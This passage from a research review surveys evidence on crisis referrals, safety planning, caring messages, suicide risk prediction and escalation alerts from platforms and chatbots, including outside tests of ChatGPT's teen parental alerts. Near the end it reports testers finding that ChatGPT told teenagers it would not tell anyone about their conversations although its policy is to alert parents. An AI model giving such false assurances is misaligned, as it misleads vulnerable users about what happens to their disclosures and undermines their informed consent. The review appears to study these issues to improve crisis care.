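The tailored message made no detectable difference to how many people pressed the helpline button. Of those who finished, 33.1% pressed it after reading the tailored message, compared with 35.7% after the general advice. The confidence interval extends to a gain of about four percentage points, so a gain as large as the nine points among Koko's respondents looks unlikely here. People who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, against 2.55), but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not check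 whether they did.

The results may differ because both Dutch groups had to name a reason, while Koko's control group was asked no question. If naming a reason is what helps, Koko's trial would show an effect and the Dutch trial would not. The two trials also measured different outcomes. Clicks are a more reliable record than self-reports, but they miss people who call later that evening.

The more useful finding may be that, across both groups, about a third of those who finished pressed the button, even though they had all said they were not very likely to contact the helpline. If everyone who dropped out is counted as a refusal, the share is 22%, still more than twice the share of ordinary test-takers who reach the contact page. Study volunteers may be more cooperative, and pressing a button is only the first step towards a conversation. Still, a final screen with one obvious way to get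 help may prompt more people to seek it than careful wording does.

### When the same prompt keeps coming back

Two of the Koko researchers later helped adapt the exchange for people who report suicidal thoughts repeatedly, whose situation is closer to that of a regular chatbot user. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, sent six short surveys a day for two weeks to 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. When someone rated their intent to end their life above 1 out of 10, a bot offered crisis services and discussed their reasons for not using them. It did this at most once a day.

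The bot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. In 165 follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons people gave for not using one were that they did not think it would help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%).

The study had no control group, and an hour is a short time. The threshold was also low, so many of these moments may not have warranted a crisis line. But the participants' doubts often came from experience. The 25 who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. This contrasts sharply with the improvements callers report at the end of a call, perhaps because people who were satisfied with their call are less likely to be in a study of continuing suicidal thoughts. A short message correcting misconceptions offers little to someone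 who has already tried the service and found it unhelpful.

### Short exercises and search-engine help boxes

A platform can also offer some help immediately. People who searched Tumblr for any of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, including slang and disguised spellings, saw links to crisis lines and then received a direct message from Koko's bot. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes how the bot led them to a short exercise that they could complete alone in one sitting. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), again including Morris, tested a similar exercise in a randomised trial on social media, where platforms usually respond to a search about suicide with little more than a hotline number. Coppersmith and colleagues cite two trials of brief automated help, and reported use of crisis services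 rose in both.

Such exercises seem to help people modestly. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single Session Interventions for Depression* describes the average effects in earlier research as typically small, though some lasted up to nine months. A longer online course had a similarly modest effect on suicidal thoughts. In a trial by van Spijker, van Straten and Kerkhof (2014), *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts*, 236 adults either used the course without guidance or went on a waiting list. After six weeks the difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which would mean that about 61% of those who took the course fared better than the average person on the waiting list. Participants had mild to moderate suicidal thoughts, so the trial is weaker evidence about severe ones. Those with a history of repeated attempts benefited more.

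Search engines use a simpler referral, a help box with a crisis line's details above the results of a suicide-related search. Evidence from these searches is harder to interpret than a trial because students, journalists and worried parents may type the same words as someone in danger. For this reason, Spahn and colleagues excluded studies that identified people by their Google searches from their review. Even a clear rise in calls after a help box appeared could have other causes, such as news of a celebrity's death that led more people to search. Unlike a search engine's help box, a chatbot can ask whether the user is worried about themselves or someone else before choosing what to offer.

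### Safety plans with follow-up calls

The strongest results come from help that continues after the first contact. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the standard form of safety planning for emergency departments, in which a trained practitioner and the patient write the plan together. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* gives a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for adults (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), which is a 43% lower risk of a suicide attempt or death. This is the largest well-supported effect on suicidal behaviour in the research on individual help described here.

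The best-known study of safety planning with follow-up calls, by Stanley and colleagues (2018), followed veterans who had visited an emergency department. Those who received a plan and calls were about half as likely to show suicidal behaviour over the next six months, and more than twice as likely to attend mental health care. *Safety Planning for Youth* calls the study a randomised trial, but *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals engaged in the adoption*, an Irish study of mobile health technology, correctly describes it as a comparison of cohorts. Some of the effect may therefore reflect differences between the hospitals or their patients.

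Better evidence comes from a trial that randomised whole emergency departments. When eight departments introduced safety planning and suicide screening for all adult patients, suicides and suicide-related health care visits combined fell by 43%. Visits probably made up most of that total, and their number depends on whether people seek care as well as on how they are. Another programme, ED-SAFE, gave patients a paper plan to fill in on their own, a list of services and a year of supportive calls, some to a relative. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* reports that attempts fell by 28%.

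All of these programmes combined a plan with something else, so the effect of the plan alone is unknown. The human part can be substantial. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, a trial of the same method with people leaving jail, one clinician wrote the plan with each person and then aimed to call them four times over six months to review it and connect them with services. The plan that Koko's tool produces in about five minutes may be useful, but it would be unreasonable to expect a 43% reduction from it.

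Results for young people are weaker. A crisis programme that involved families and included a safety plan raised attendance at follow-up care from 76% to 92%. But according to *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a review of recent research, none of the large trials it covered changed suicidal thoughts or attempts, although one phone app seemed to help those with a recent attempt. The *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* tried a similar plan by chat with adolescents who had recent suicidal thoughts. It randomised 51 of them among three interventions, far too few to measure an effect on attempts.

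### Caring messages

Caring messages are a much lighter form of follow-up. They are short notes, sent over months, that wish the person well and remind them that help exists. They cost little and a chatbot company could easily send them, so it matters whether they work.

Earlier results were mixed. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes one trial in which postcards did not reduce repeat attempts and an Iranian study in which they did. It also describes a French trial in which 605 patients received either a follow-up call or usual care, with no significant difference between the groups.

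The largest evaluation, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024), followed 94,310 veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. The crisis line sent them nine cards over a year, signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The researchers randomised only the signature, and it made no difference. Within a year, 7.6% of those sent a clinician's cards and 7.4% of those sent a peer's attempted suicide.

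Reger and colleagues tested whether the letters worked by comparing 87,926 recipients with veterans who had mostly called before the programme began. Attempt rates were almost identical, at 7.7% with letters and 7.8% without. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from a 5% reduction to a 9% increase. The study counted attempts that appeared in health records, so if the letters brought more veterans into care, staff may have recorded attempts they would otherwise have missed, which could hide a benefit.

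The letters seem to have increased the use of care, but the increase appears only after statistical adjustment. Recipients started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate after adjustment, but the raw share who received any was lower, at 70.9% compared with 75.1%. The groups called at different times, with many recipients calling during the pandemic, and recipients had used less care in the year before. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that changes direction because of it is less reliable than one from a randomised comparison.

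A chatbot company that sent similar notes would have little reason to expect fewer suicide attempts. Getting consent would be less difficult, since only 70 veterans in the signature comparison asked for the letters to stop.

### Warm handoffs

If people drop out between a referral and the help they were referred to, introducing them to the next helper should reduce dropout. The closest test is of a programme that began in March 2018 at one psychiatric centre in Copenhagen. Patients met their outpatient staff before discharge and again within a week, and staff involved their relatives. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* matched 7,604 of these discharges with similar ones from other centres.

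After six months, the odds of a suicide attempt were 10% higher at the centre with the handoffs (confidence interval 11% lower to 35% higher). Only 25 patients died by suicide across all the centres, too few to draw useful conclusions about deaths. The patients were not randomised, so those at the centre with the handoffs may have been more unwell in ways the matching did not account for.

The Copenhagen patients already had an outpatient service, but a chatbot user who has never sought help may have nobody. That user probably has more to gain from a handoff, and the first thing to measure is whether they reach a person at all. Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues (2026) will address a similar question in a French trial. According to their protocol, *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, they will compare professional help delivered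 over social media with a list of resources, which is much closer to what a chatbot provides when it gives out a phone number.

### Alerts to clinicians

Software can also prompt the helper instead of the person at risk. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model uses health records to estimate how likely a patient is to attempt suicide within 30 days. When the estimate is high, the system alerts the doctor during the appointment. The team piloted the alerts in neurology clinics because they may be most useful where doctors rarely deal with suicide prevention, according to Walsh's summary in *Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2023).

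In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared a suicide risk alert that interrupted the doctor with a pop-up to a passive notice in the patient's electronic chart. Across 596 appointments, doctors decided to screen the patient for suicide risk after 42% of the pop-ups but only 4% of the passive notices.

This effect on doctors' decisions is one of the clearest in the field, but the trial was far too small to show whether patients were safer. A pop-up that works in a six-month trial may also work less well once doctors are used to dismissing it. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a larger test of a risk model in three health systems, with the aim of catching patients who skip a screening questionnaire or deny suicidal thoughts on it.

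The result makes it more plausible that the prominence of a chatbot's prompt matters a lot. A crisis banner above the conversation is more like the passive notice. But doctors have a professional duty to respond to a warning, whereas a distressed user who gets a pop-up mid-sentence may close the app.

### Trials of AI chatbots

No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether ChatGPT, Claude or another general-purpose chatbot reduces suicidal thoughts or leads more people to seek help. The closest trials tested products built for mental health care. In a 2021 pilot of Jaspr Health, an app for suicidal patients in emergency departments, patients who used it received more of the recommended care and were less agitated, but the app was not a generative chatbot.

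Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first well-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health. They tested their chatbot, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. This is encouraging for people with depression, but the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. How an unmonitored chatbot affects someone in a suicidal crisis therefore remains unknown from this trial.

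Researchers exclude people at high risk to protect them, and ethics committees often expect this, particularly when the comparison group gets nothing for weeks. The Koko and Dutch trials avoided the problem because both groups in each trial received a referral. Chatbot companies could do the same by comparing two replies that experts consider acceptable, both with a crisis line's details. Such a trial would show which reply works better, but not whether talking to the chatbot is better than not talking to it.

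### What this means for a referral

The simplest improvement is probably to put one clear button in the referral that opens a text conversation. People who are already typing seem to prefer text. In the Koko trial, 18.5% of the treated people who replied had used a text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. When Coppersmith and colleagues' bot asked which kind of service people wanted to see, 81 answers favoured text and 19 favoured a call. However, text is also the service where 988 has the least spare capacity.

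Asking what puts the person off is also worth trying, though the evidence for it is weaker. Koko's researchers left out one common reason, that people felt they were in no real danger and could cope alone, because they could not tell from a single post whether it was true. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was similar, that people's problems were not serious enough. A chatbot that has read the whole conversation could do better than a fixed menu by responding to what the person has described. It should also be accurate about the risks of calling. Koko's figure of under 1% for active rescue dates from 2017, and a chatbot shouldn't promise that nobody will call the police.

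Someone who has already turned down a crisis line probably needs a different suggestion. de Beaumont's *How Do Americans Seek Help in Mental Health Crises* reports that most adults who had a mental health crisis in the past year sought help, but few used 988 or a mobile crisis team. They more often turned to a doctor or therapist they knew, or to informal support. A chatbot could help that person write a message to their own therapist or a friend, then ask the next day whether they had sent it. No trial has tested this, but the programmes with the best results also used follow-up.

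Companies could find out quickly which of these changes raise uptake. A trial with a good chance of detecting the difference between 16.1% and 20.5%, Koko's more cautious estimate, would need about 1,200 people in each group. By OpenAI's estimate, that many people raise suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT in less than an hour. Deciding what to tell participants would be harder than recruiting them. Koko relied on its terms of service for consent, and Jaroszewski and colleagues ask to what extent people should know that an app is experimenting with the help it offers. A company could ask users in advance, when they are not in crisis, whether they would take part in such tests and be asked a day later whether they had reached anyone.

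## Predicting risk and alerting others

A referral leaves the next step to the person at risk, but escalation alerts someone else, so whoever sends the alert must judge whether the person is in enough danger to justify it. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to predict who will die by suicide, with little success. Recognising that somebody is in crisis now is easier, and most of the case for alerts depends on it.

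### How well anyone can predict suicide

In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies that had followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor, from diagnoses to past attempts. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) write in *Suicide risk assessment* that the analysis found any single factor predicted suicide only marginally better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years.

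Clinicians don't rely on single factors, so that finding may understate how well they can predict risk. Combining factors helps, but still produces many false alarms and missed cases. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, 5.5% of those rated high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the rest, and 44% of the patients who died by suicide had not been rated high-risk. Clinical judgement was no better in a separate analysis of self-harm after discharge from hospital, in which clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who went on to harm themselves as not at risk.

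Suicidal thoughts, the sign a chatbot is most likely to pick up, predict suicide less well than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites a meta-analysis of patients with mood disorders, in which those who had suicidal thoughts had 1.49 times the odds of suicide of those who did not, with a confidence interval (0.92 to 2.42) that includes no difference. The association was much stronger in a study of more than 80,000 people who filled in a depression questionnaire. Yet even among those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, only 0.3% died by suicide over four years, compared with 0.03% of those who reported none.

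Many researchers hoped that machine learning would do better, because it can weigh thousands of factors at once. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Three measures matter here:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who go on to have the outcome whom the test flags. For suicide, in studies that followed whole groups of patients, it was 45%.
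- Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the test correctly leaves alone. It was 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. It was 6%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and not accurate enough to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. They attribute some of the earlier optimism to the many studies that compared people known to have harmed themselves with a selected group who had not, a design that tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. In those studies the algorithms identified 82% of self-harm cases, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so even the lower figures may be too high.

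*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* quotes an earlier review of 17 prediction models, which concluded that accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero".

These algorithms mostly used hospital records and insurance claims. A system that reads what someone writes during a crisis has more recent information and might do better, but no published study seems to have tested this by linking chatbot conversations to later deaths.

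### Why rare outcomes defeat good tests

The main obstacle is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group before anyone applies a test. Suppose a company's software has flagged 1,000,000 users for talking about suicide, and 1,000 of them will die by suicide within a year. The company then applies a second test to pick out those who will die. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better overall than most of the algorithms above. It picks out 800 of the 1,000 people who will die and misses the other 200. It also picks out 10% of the remaining 999,000 users, or 99,900 people. The positive predictive value is therefore 800 out of 100,700, or about 0.8%.

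In general, if *p* is the base rate and *L* is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, the positive predictive value is

*L* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p* + *L* × *p*).

*L* is 8 in the example and was about 10 in the studies of suicide that Spittal and colleagues pooled. They calculated what a test with an *L* of 10 would achieve in different groups.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
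|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, and only the group and the outcome change. A company could try to compensate with a stricter test, but with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.92% for half of the people flagged in the example to be true cases. In practice, a higher threshold would also miss more of the people who will die.

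Predicting suicide over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the groups at highest risk. They estimated 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a day. Their model assumes that the test is equally accurate over every period. A test that detects sudden changes could do better over a day than over a year, so the one-day figure may be too high. Even so, the test would have to be many times better before it could be used to decide whether to send someone an ambulance that night.

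### When an uncertain alert is worth sending

A prediction that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still be useful if acting on it takes little time or effort. Suppose the company in the example sends a kind message to all 100,700 people flagged, and the message lowers their risk of suicide by 5%. That would prevent 40 deaths, or one for every 2,500 messages, and the other recipients would lose a minute. The 5% is invented, and the trials of caring letters give reason to doubt that a message alone would achieve it. But sending the messages could be worthwhile even if the true effect were much smaller.

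If the company sent police instead, and the visits lowered the risk by 25%, they would prevent 200 deaths, or about one for every 500 visits. Nearly all of the visits would be to people who were not going to die by suicide, and a visit can mean officers at the door, a night in hospital or neighbours finding out. It could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot again. No police force could make the 100,700 extra visits this would require.

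Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation that supports a similar point about cost-effectiveness. A programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective even if the test used to select people found only 17% of true cases, at 95% specificity. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a test that found 36% to be cost-effective. They object that such a test would still miss most of the people who need help.

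That objection is much weaker for software. A chatbot can give a careful reply and a referral to everyone who mentions suicide, at almost no extra cost, so it doesn't need to predict who will die. Only expensive or intrusive responses have to be rationed, and wrong predictions do the most harm with those responses.

### Recognising a crisis that is already under way

In a severity-based approach to suicide, the clinician asks about current suicidal thoughts, intent and planning, and how close the person is to acting, then matches the response to the answers. Teismann and colleagues, who use this term, compare the approach to treating chest pain, where doctors don't need to know that a patient will die before they examine him. The reasoning is that a serious and plausible threat deserves attention even if nobody can quantify it.

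A far larger share of alerts would be correct if the test looked for a current suicidal crisis. Suppose 300,000 of the million flagged users are in such a crisis at the time of the conversation, and the test has the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 240,000 people who are in crisis and 70,000 who are not, giving a positive predictive value of 77%. Most of those 240,000 would survive whether or not anyone intervened, but they still need help, so an alert that leads a friend to check on one of them is not a false alarm in any ordinary sense.

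Research on chat text in 2026 has mostly addressed this kind of recognition. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) argues that systems must grade the risk in what people write. Without grades, a company has to treat every disclosure as an emergency, which would exhaust crisis services, or respond to all of them mildly and fail people in immediate danger. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) covers 20,000 real mental health conversations, including chats with an AI therapist called Ash. An AI model judged whether a conversation should have been flagged. It was instructed to distinguish ordinary exhaustion from suicidal thoughts that people express indirectly or play down. Agreement with such a judge shows how well a system recognizes risk in a conversation, but provides no evidence about what the person did next.

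Detectors also miss crises in which the person never brings up suicide. Teismann and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone, and that 11% to 17% of people who attempt suicide describe no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Some people who tell no one else may still tell a chatbot.

Severity alone doesn't determine when force is justified either, because most people in a severe crisis will not die in the near term. Teismann and colleagues discuss a proposal to allow coercion only when a person cannot make decisions about their own safety. Clinicians judge this by checking whether the person understands the situation, sees how it applies to them, can weigh the options and can state a consistent choice. They disagree about how to do this even face to face, because hopelessness and extreme distress can distort reasoning. The judgment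 is much harder for a reviewer who has only a transcript and a few minutes.

### Facebook, schools and veterans' hospitals

Three large systems have been escalating suicide risk for years, and they differ mainly in who gets the alert.

Facebook began using software in 2017 to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. It considered friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?", and sent worrying posts to human reviewers, who could show the user sources of support or contact the emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook's parent company, Meta, gives a newer figure of more than 19,000 referrals a year. That is over five times as high, but it includes Instagram and may count something different.

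Both numbers lack outcome data that Meta could have reported, such as how many of these people were in danger, how many visits were mistakes, how many people were hospitalised against their will and how many later attempted suicide. Ian Barnett and John Torous complained in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that Facebook was running a public health programme without the openness and ethical oversight that medical researchers must accept. Facebook left the European Union out of the system because of privacy law. Comparing similar users inside and outside the EU could have shown whether the system helped, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

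American schools use software from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices. For a 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, school staff told Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, about pupils whose risk nobody would otherwise have noticed. But the researchers found very little research on how accurate the software is or whether it helps pupils. The evidence of benefit is largely anecdotes from people who saw the successes, and these are much less likely to include pupils whom the software missed or whom an alert made afraid to speak up.

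Alerts from schools can also lead to police contact, which parents may not expect. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 44% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said that police had contacted at least one pupil because of it. That figure covers every kind of flagged behaviour, so the share of police contacts that concerned suicide is unknown.

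The best evidence comes from REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs launched in 2017. Each month a statistical model ranks patients by their estimated risk of suicide and selects the top 0.1% at each hospital. The programme alerts a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts them and asks whether they need anything more. John McCarthy and colleagues evaluated the programme in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, comparing patients above the cut-off with others just below it, and with similar patients from before the programme began. Patients in the programme attended more appointments, received more safety plans and had about 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts over six months, but there was no detectable difference in deaths from suicide.

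Like the Vanderbilt alerts, REACH VET prompts a professional who already has a duty to the patient. Its predictions are no more reliable than those that Spittal and colleagues criticise, but the response is a phone call from a familiar clinic, so a wrong prediction does little harm. The reported 5% fall in attempts is small and does not come from a randomised trial. It is still more evidence of benefit than Facebook or the school software companies have, partly because the hospitals hold the records needed to track what happens to patients afterwards.

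### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

The only detailed outside test so far of chatbot alerts to parents and friends produced poor results. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

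Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a test in which testers posed as teenagers in crisis on accounts linked to a parent's. They sent 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource. The parent accounts received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Neither alert was repeated when further worrying conversations followed.

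In a separate test on more than a dozen new accounts, testers discussed these subjects for up to an hour and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that all of the institute's testing produced only four alerts, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the system would be least likely to alert a parent when a teenager confides for the first time.

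The psychiatrists judged which prompts called for a crisis resource, which takes less serious risk than telling a parent. OpenAI says it sends notices in "limited high-risk situations", so many of the 251 serious prompts may have fallen below its threshold by design. The two alerts therefore don't show that the system caught only 0.8% of the cases it should have. To calculate a miss rate, the institute would also have needed a judgement on which conversations a parent ought to hear about. The long conversations that produced no alert are harder to excuse. Fowler describes one, lasting 30 minutes, in which a tester wrote of needing to make a plan to end their life and stick to it.

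OpenAI disputes the findings. It told reporters that linking two accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report, the company thinks most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. It says that once accounts are linked, it has committed to notifying parents within an hour.

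Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. That could still fall within OpenAI's "several hours", but Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period. OpenAI could resolve the dispute by publishing when each link became active and whether its software flagged the conversations. Even if the company is right, a worried parent who sets up the controls in the evening may have no protection until the next day.

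In tests after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. For prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share suggesting a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The institute must have counted more than hotlines as referrals, or the miss rate would have been far higher. ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks, so the teen version may not have caused the declines.

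For many teenagers, an alert would never become possible. OpenAI's software is supposed to recognise under-18s who have registered as adults. Over a week, the testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts that hinted at or plainly stated a younger age. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester wrote that she was 13 and ChatGPT's reply referred to her age.

### What OpenAI has reported

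When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed the figures outsiders would need to judge the alerts: how many families had linked accounts, how long notices took to arrive, and how often the system failed to send a notice it should have sent. OpenAI had earlier described "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, without giving a number.

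OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October, the same day as the assessment. According to Reuters, the report found that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats end within five minutes anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder. The figures Reuters reported are not enough to answer any of Torney and Radesky's questions.

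A useful report would need to add only the number of linked accounts, conversations flagged, alerts sent after review, and parents who later said the alert was justified. Estimating missed cases would also require a sample of unflagged conversations from families who had consented.

The difficulty for adults is finding and setting up Trusted Contact. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, had trouble locating it four months after its launch and warned that setting it up may be a challenge for someone in crisis. The chosen person must also accept an invitation, so a user who starts looking for the feature during a crisis probably won't have it set up in time. OpenAI could offer it when people open an account, or a few days after a difficult conversation.

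### Objections to alerting others

Most alerts will be false alarms if they are treated as predictions of death. But a parent or friend needs to know whether someone is struggling, and software with human review can be right about that much more often. An alert should therefore say something like "she may be having a hard time, please check in", which remains true even if she was never going to die, rather than that her life is in danger. If false alarms come often, parents may still stop reading them, just as doctors learn to dismiss pop-ups. Meta is running a bigger risk of this than OpenAI because it alerts parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

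Active rescue is harder to defend. Someone who has already begun an attempt may die without an ambulance, and few people would want a company that knew about it to do nothing. But responding to an attempt in progress is different from acting on a forecast, and such emergencies account for a small part of the conversations in which people mention suicide. A company also cannot assume that someone is safe because the police took them to hospital. Teismann and colleagues use a suicide rate of about 2,950 per 100,000 people a year for the first week after discharge from psychiatric hospital, roughly 200 times the American average. Patients were at high risk before they went in, so this doesn't prove that admission harms them.

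The obvious compromise is to have a trained person speak to the user before the police are called. A crisis counsellor can ask where someone is, whether anyone is with them and whether they would accept help, and many emergencies may be resolved in that conversation. Companies would need a warm handoff, which none of them has yet built. Meta's plan to contact emergency services would be easier to judge if Meta explained whether a counsellor will speak to the user first.

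**Unsafe homes.** Some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home. Notifying a violent parent, or one who would throw out a gay son, could put a child in more danger than notifying no one. OpenAI leaves the conversation itself out of its notices, which keeps the teenager's secrets but doesn't help if a parent reacts to any sign of trouble with rage. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem for adults because the user picks the recipient. Teenagers could similarly name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, who would get the notice if reviewers saw signs of abuse in the conversation. Reviewers would still make mistakes, and a company that offered this would have to explain to parents why they might not be told.

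Privacy is a concern because strangers at a company may read some of the most private things a person has written. Advance consent is the best answer to this concern and the strongest feature of Trusted Contact. OpenAI quotes Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, on the value of choosing a trusted person in advance while keeping one's autonomy. Teenagers' consent is less reliable, because a 13-year-old whose parent sends an invitation may not feel free to refuse.

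Consent also depends on the chatbot giving truthful answers about alerts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted by Tech Times UK, described ChatGPT telling teenage testers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations, even though the service's stated policy is to alert parents. A teenager who believes that and later learns that a parent was alerted has good reason to feel betrayed. This should be one of the easiest faults to fix, by giving the chatbot access to the alert setting and having it tell users whether alerts are on when they ask.

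### Do alerts make people stop confiding?

The most serious objection is that people will simply say less, which would weaken a chatbot's replies and referrals too.

Indirect evidence suggests that people share less when they fear being monitored or reported. For the 2020 paper *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because the school might be monitoring them. Fear of a call to the police was also among the main reasons Koko's users gave for avoiding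 crisis services. All these findings are self-reported, and the survey of pupils was not specifically about suicide.

The more an alert lowers the risk of death, the more people it can deter from confiding in a chatbot before it does net harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's replies and referrals lower the risk of death by 5% among people who confide in it. If notices to a chosen friend reach 40% of these people and lower their risk by 10%, they add 4 percentage points to the overall reduction. The notices would then do more good than harm unless about 44% of people stopped confiding. If the company instead sends police to 2% of people and this halves their risk, it adds 1 point, and the policy would do net harm if only 17% stopped. This contrast probably holds in practice, because a few police visits can frighten many people who will never receive one.

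Blanchard and Farber's results suggest that the kind of consequence matters more than whether someone else will know. If so, a company can limit the damage by stating plainly what it will do, when, and whom it will tell. Somebody who knows that the worst outcome is a text to her sister may well keep talking. A vague warning that a conversation "may be reviewed" leaves people to imagine that the company will call the police.

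No published study seems to have measured how disclosure changes when a chatbot starts sending alerts. Meta is well placed to run one because it launched its alerts in four countries first, so some supervised teenagers had them for several months while others did not. If the share of supervised teenagers who mentioned self-harm to Meta AI fell in those four countries and held steady elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the alerts were discouraging teenagers from disclosing it. Meta already counts these conversations, since its software has to find them before it can alert anyone.

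## Tests of chatbot replies with simulated users

Alerts reach few users, but everyone who mentions suicide to a chatbot gets a reply. Replies are also much easier to study than alerts or referrals, because researchers can message a chatbot and grade its answer. In the newest tests, leading general-purpose chatbots seldom write anything plainly harmful to a person in crisis and nearly always mention some form of human help, but they do much less to calm the person. Nobody has yet shown that people who get higher-scoring replies do better afterward.

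### How the tests work

In these tests, a chatbot replies to a simulated user in distress, and a grader assesses the replies using a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or should not do. Clinicians often write the user's messages in advance. Every chatbot then gets the same messages, but the messages cannot change in response to the chatbot's replies. Alternatively, a person or another AI model can play the user.

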